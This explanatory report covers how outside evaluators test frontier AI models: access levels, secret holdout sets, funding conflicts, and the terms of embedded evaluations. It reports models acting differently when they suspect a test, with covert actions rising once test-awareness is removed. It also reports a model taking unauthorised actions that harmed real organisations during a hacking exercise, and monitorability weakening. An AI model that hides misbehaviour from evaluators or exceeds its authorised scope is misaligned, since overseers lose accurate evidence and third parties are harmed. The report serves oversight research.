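To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, researchers have to change that suspicion and keep everything else the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by editing its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't run this experiment, because it can't rewrite a model's reasoning.

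Reasoning traces don't show everything either. Anthropic used white-box tools on Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such awareness in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but the newer model may either suspect tests less often or just mention its suspicions less often. Outsiders also have little independent evidence about how far to trust written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that what developers publish on this rests largely on their own evaluations, and recommends an audit with deeper access. The need for one may be growing, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from its tests of unreleased models that several properties that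 make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 95% of evaluation runs, the evaluator will measure a misbehavior rate of about 2% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%), roughly a tenth of the rate in use that the model takes to be real. With reliable reasoning traces, the evaluator could look separately at the runs without suspicion, but there would be only about 50 of these in 1,000 runs. With tools to suppress the suspicion, the evaluator could use all 1,000.

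Anthropic has tools that can suppress a model's internal signals of evaluation awareness. When it used them on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have equivalent tools whenever a developer uses them in its own tests.

Frequent suspicion of being tested doesn't show that a model behaves better because of it. A model could suspect tests just as often and behave the same way regardless, in which case its test results would be accurate. Anthropic looked more directly for such an effect in Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from the company's automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's system card gives little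 or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think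 everything is simulated.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. More runs of the same test wouldn't settle this, because either cause would produce the same good behaviour.

### What evaluators hide from developers

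Evaluators also keep some questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. SecureBio has a holdout set that it shares with no outside organisation, and it regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on its other questions. If a model scored 80% on questions that others had seen and 60% on equally hard holdout questions, the most likely explanation would be that it had been trained on the first set or something close to it.

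SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests. These are strings of characters so unlikely to occur by chance that finding one on a public website or in a model's output suggests the test has leaked. When SecureBio runs private tests for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only summary statistics. A developer that knew which questions its model had failed could train the model on them. SecureBio also forbids companies from training on any part of its tests.

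It is hard for an evaluator to keep questions secret from a developer, because each question normally goes to the developer's servers, where the company could record it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with a school exam, where candidates remember only a little of what they saw. A holdout set may therefore become less secret each time someone uses it, even if nobody publishes it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a good arrangement has to protect the evaluator's questions as well as the developer's model.

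Private questions may also make a test harder for a model to recognise. Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research had observed by May 2026. According to Kili Technology, Meta found that the model identified 19.8% of samples from public safety benchmarks as likely tests, but only 2.0% of samples from Meta's new internal benchmarks. The internal benchmarks may have differed in other ways, such as being more realistic, so secrecy may not explain the whole gap.

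Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. CORE-Bench's team corrected its scores after an Anthropic researcher pointed out problems with the grading. A company that receives only a summary score is much less likely to notice that a grader rejected correct answers. Readers of a private benchmark also have to trust its maker, who may sell services to the companies it ranks.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and exact scoring rule) private and publishing its design, which covers what the benchmark aims to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose makers keep current questions confidential but publish specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes both content and design, so anyone can check it, but a developer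 can also train on it. Scale AI's SEAL keeps its datasets private and reveals only some of its design.

This division would help the regulator in the persuasion example, who needed to know how many unsafe models would pass the test but did not need to see the questions. But a published study can show how many would pass only if someone has tried the test on models already known to be unsafe. Unlike a college, which eventually learns its students' grades, an evaluator may never find out whether a model that passed was safe.

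### Can developers share access safely?

Developers worry that deeper access will expose their most valuable secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, identifies seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test has ended. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that even token probabilities, a limited form of grey-box access, can reveal details of a model's architecture.

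One solution is to let evaluators run white-box tests without having a copy of the model. They send instructions to the developer's computers, which run them and return the results but not the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it allows every attack and fine-tuning test that full access does. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also examine technical safeguards for deeper remote testing.

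Other methods could protect both sides' secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In principle, a developer's model could answer an evaluator's questions inside one, and only the score would leave it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove a claim about a model or its data without revealing either. But Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

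The right protection depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system on site, using OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On-site access can be safer than remote access, which requires the developer to expose passwords and internal systems over the internet.

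Devices cannot stop an evaluator from remembering a training method, so secrets short enough to remember need legal protection. Evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements and promise not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites American law, which bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work at a bank they have supervised. Under a strict enough rule of this kind, evaluators might be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than the developer's own researchers, who may be free to join one immediately.

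## Does it matter who pays for the test and picks the evaluator?

Even an evaluator with deep access to a model may produce a misleading report if it has a reason to please the developer, such as knowing that the developer is paying and can hire someone else next time. Nobody has run an experiment on this with AI evaluators, but economists have run one with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

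Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its smoke and waste water. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

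Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, got a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
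- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

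Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

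The new system made these false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

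Nearly all of the reduction from honest audits came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over.

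Because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, they can't tell how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when the bonus began. Backchecks may have helped too, because auditors working under the old system were more accurate when the engineers had recently checked one of their plants. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing numbers.

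Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Each plant still pays for its own audit, but the price is fixed and software now assigns the auditor at random. If the reform still works in this form, who pays matters less than whether paying gives the plant any control.

### Drug trials

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, though no comparable experiment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on drug and device studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

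Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of the independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Cochrane couldn't tell whether sponsorship affected the harms that studies reported, because the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

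The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A trial can pass every check and still favour the sponsor, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. A developer does something similar when it compares its model with a rival model running in a poor harness.

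Some of the gap may arise because a company is more likely to pay for a large trial if it already has good reason to think the drug works. Sponsored trials might then succeed more often without any bias. The same explanation may apply to newer figures. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results that favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding, and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding.

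### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator who expects to lose the next contract after a bad report has the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The drug trials suggest that checking whether an evaluator followed good procedure may not be enough, since a sponsor can influence the design of the test.

Gujarat's solution is harder to copy in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney a few days later. A second AI evaluator could also rerun a test and catch an invented score. But if both evaluators gave a dangerous model too small a budget, they would agree and both be wrong. An accuracy bonus has the same weakness, because the fund paying it needs to know the right answer.

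Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only some of the few dozen outside AI evaluators can test for a particular danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A small market does give each evaluator more to lose from a bad reputation, but Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

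The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could penalise the dirtiest plants. If nobody can penalise an AI developer for a bad result, a more honest evaluation may inform the public without making the model any safer.

### FrontierMath

The best-known AI case is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Leading models scored less than 2% on it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored just over 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support.

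OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at its core and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep private. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore run most of the test privately as often as it liked.

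Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew nothing about this. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email, so some of them assumed that no AI company would see the solutions.

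Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied with an apology. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later clarified that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, but not systematically. So the contract explains why the mathematicians weren't told OpenAI's name, but Epoch was responsible for leaving some of them unaware that any AI company was involved.

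Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor wondered how anyone could check this. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing each new version on the same problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had finished the holdout set and run its own test of the model.

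OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured a score of about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describe several differences between the two tests:

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Unreleased version | Released version, tuned for chat and products |
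| Budget | "Aggressive" use of computing power | Possibly smaller |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's, possibly less powerful |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |

OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but the higher one made the headlines. A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported 32% when the model could use a programming tool, while Epoch measured 11% in its own harness.

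Differences in the model, budget and harness could explain these gaps, so they don't show that OpenAI cheated. A better test of whether access to the solutions helped would compare o3's score on the problems OpenAI could see with its score on equally hard holdout problems, under the same conditions. Without that comparison, readers had to trust OpenAI, which was harder after they learned that it had paid for the benchmark and kept this quiet.

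Epoch promised to tell future contributors about any industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. It has also paid for some later work on FrontierMath with philanthropic money. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to the benchmark.

The o3 scores are now only of historical interest. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised the scores but left the rankings much the same. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the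 record on Epoch's combined index of mathematical ability, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

That month, Epoch also announced a new benchmark of 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved, so a sponsor could not get the solutions in advance.

### When a rival comes first

Paying for a benchmark doesn't guarantee the top score on it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but its GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest problems, well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A competitor also came first on GDPval, a test OpenAI created and launched in September 2025. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial analysis. Experienced professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5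 did so in just under 40%.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing GDPval results in which a rival's model did best. They suggest that a developer can design a fair test despite having a stake in the result, and that blind grading by outsiders can help. But readers see only the tests that developers publish, so GDPval can't show how often companies withhold tests that a rival won.

A test can also benefit its sponsor without ranking the sponsor's model first. If businesses conclude from GDPval that AI can do professional work, OpenAI will gain customers along with Anthropic. Tests for dangerous abilities are different because a bad result could delay a release or bring in regulators. All developers might prefer an easy safety test, so a rival's good score would be poor evidence that the test was fair.

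### Separating the payer from the evaluator

In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company being audited hires the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this arrangement went wrong with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

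Developers could pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. The two decisions are separate, as these arrangements show:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed price | Software, at random |
| Reviews ordered by Britain's financial regulator | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm |
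| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for AI | AI companies, through a compulsory fund | The fund's administrator |

With a pooled fund, no company pays its own evaluator directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors who pool their money may face antitrust problems.

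Their template is TÜV, the German inspection system. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect boilers. But those owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections, since a faulty boiler could destroy their own property. AI developers may have a weaker reason, because other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model.

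Developers could also leave a voluntary fund, or let it run out of money. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people can post. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on the company for more. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory, as American law already does to fund the body that oversees company auditors. This would require new legislation, an administrator to collect and spend the money, and another body to supervise the administrator.

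If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, the developer can't choose a lenient one. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would submit plans and prices, and the administrator would compare prices only among evaluators good enough to do the work. A developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

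An evaluator who depends on the administrator for work may try to please the administrator. If the administrator is close to the government, it may want a particular result for political reasons. Assigning evaluators at random would reduce this risk, but it might send a cybersecurity specialist to test for biological dangers unless the administrator first limited the choice to qualified evaluators. If only two or three were qualified, there would be little choice left to randomise.

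A fixed fee prevents the developer from paying more for a good result. In Gujarat, the fee was high enough to cover real measurements, and the backchecks made it risky to skip them. The right fee is harder to set for AI evaluations because the cost of computing varies so much. An evaluator could keep more of a flat fee by using a smaller token budget. The fund could avoid this by paying for computing separately.

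Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators in stages, such as after they collect data and after they deliver evidence that others can inspect. They would not pay extra for finding more failures, because that would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. Someone would still have to check the quality of the work, since an evaluator can run a poor test and still deliver every document on time.

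Rotation limits how long an evaluator can depend on one client. Koivula and Tlaie would require it for AI, as Britain does for the auditors of listed companies. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit under the old system, when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Rotation probably does little if the company can also choose the next auditor. Each new evaluator also has to learn how the developer's systems work from scratch. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time.

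All of these arrangements can fail if the evaluator also earns money from the developer in some other way. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

Governments and charities could pay instead of developers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls for both to fund continuing evaluations outside the leading AI companies. But Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable funding too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. It can also make an evaluator dependent on one donor. For example, in October 2026, Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving and $451,000 from the next funder on its list.

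## On what terms do outside evaluators test frontier models?

Before outsiders can test an unreleased model, they have to agree with its developer on how long they get, which versions and documents they see, which employees they can talk to and what they can publish. The developer can refuse any of these requests, and evaluators who reject its terms can't test the model. NPR describes this as a "lopsided power dynamic". Evaluators can strengthen their position by agreeing among themselves on minimum conditions for an independent test, and AEF-1 is their main attempt to do this.

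### AEF-1, condition by condition

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it meets each condition. That account is a good guide to what the standard means in practice.

The evaluator needs enough access and resources to answer its question. SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, to test what an ordinary user could get from the model. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to test what an attacker could get after breaking the safeguards. If a developer supplies only the near-final version and it refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, SecureBio doesn't know how much someone could learn from the model by getting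 past the refusal.

The standard requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman's (2026) critical reading of it. The rule doesn't forbid payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money for other tests, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results.

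Evaluators also have to disclose potential conflicts of interest. On the checklist, for example, they must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. They must disclose any stake a competitor owns in their organization as well.

SecureBio chooses its own methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but it has no right to remove a result because it is unfavorable.

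The evaluator has to describe its methods and results well enough for readers to interpret them. SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the harness and settings it used, the model versions it received and how long it had them. It leaves out details that could help someone build a weapon, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

An evaluator can meet most of these conditions on its own, but only the developer can grant access. When SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its report. Too little access usually makes a model look weaker and safer than it is.

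### SecureBio at two companies

SecureBio has tested several unreleased models for dangerous biological abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests like these, SecureBio chooses the tasks and how to score them. The developer decides which version of the model SecureBio gets, how long it has access, and whether the results are good enough to release the model. When the results are suitable for the public, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

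SecureBio has much less control in its current work for Anthropic, a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic made the claim, chose the evidence for it and set the pass mark before SecureBio became involved. SecureBio can decide whether the argument is sound, but according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish the review.

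This doesn't fit easily with SecureBio's promise to keep control of its public reports. That promise covers every "model assessment", though, and a review of a company's written argument may not count as one. Anthropic would also find it harder to suppress a bad review than its veto suggests, because it has told the public that the review is under way and people would notice if nothing appeared. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this one.

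### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic went much deeper. A German translation of its report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed staff and examined internal data on computing power and the main stages of training, along with Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for future models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of the models METR learned about had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased.

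Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in its benchmark progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept its old pace. METR's understanding of what might slow the company down also changed several times as METR received more detailed information. An evaluator with less access might have published one of the earlier views.

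METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Using these and other internal data, it concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports. An outsider with only the public version could have questioned the report's reasoning but couldn't have checked it against the private version or the other internal data.

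Even so, METR controlled fewer of the test's conditions than SecureBio does in an ordinary pre-release test. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and METR ran no new tasks to produce it. METR warned that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which could make the speed-up look larger than it is. METR also relied partly on what Anthropic's employees told it. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR cautioned that such answers are hard to interpret, much as it had when Anthropic relied on a survey in February.

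METR did control the interpretation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. In return, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

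Anthropic used its right to remove much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR responded with a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. It also admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The people who had seen the evidence were very unsure how to combine it, so a reader who could see it might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

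McCandlish accepts in his statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, because if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, a detailed explanation of how Anthropic does it could increase the danger. But the same redaction can serve both purposes, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the details public.

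### What the Forum asked for in September

By the time METR was halfway through this work, developers had promised evaluators more permanent access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to have evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document committing them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. None of these promises settled what the evaluators would be allowed to see or publish.

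The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, tried to settle it. More than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them anything that depends on their findings.
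2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should protect only critical interests, such as security or intellectual property, and the process should have a time limit.
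4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees. The only exceptions should protect the data of customers and other third parties.

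The letter goes further than AEF-1 on several points. It rules out other significant business with a developer, whereas AEF-1 relies more on disclosure. It also sets a level of access that companies should grant, so that an evaluator doesn't have to report afterwards that it had too little. But the letter isn't binding, and its signatories wanted someone to turn such conditions into enforceable rules.

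### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will test models and safeguards, try to make models misbehave, and assess whether models act as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

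The arrangement is in tension with the letter's first condition. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic eventually wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. The letter allows direct payment if it doesn't depend on the findings, but a developer that pays its evaluator and can replace it has the kind of influence that Gujarat's reform took away from factories. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If it does a significant amount of that work with Anthropic, the letter would disqualify it.

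The terms for METR are clearer and, in most respects, better. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

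METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The letter makes an exception for customer data but not for architecture. Whether withholding the architecture breaks the fifth condition depends on whether Anthropic's own risk assessors can see it. Developers have some reason to fear a leak even from an honest evaluator. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

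These terms came after a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

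Readers of a report by one of Anthropic's "embedded evaluators" need to know which one wrote it, because Anthropic does not offer them all the same terms as METR. It plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is at the highest level. In October, Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

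### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. It promised that they would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four have quite different jobs and work under different terms.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Over four months, its team of six will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will examine four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't tried it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide selected models, training data, earlier versions and records of suspicious behaviour.

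Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when a conclusion rests on it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

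The rule is partly sensible, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it makes some problems much harder to report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and the only record is a private conversation. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not what it was. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these restrictions from Apollo's own announcement.

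METR will look for misbehaviour in a training run that OpenAI chose, its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour, so it has more control over the tests than it had when it analysed Anthropic's existing data. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

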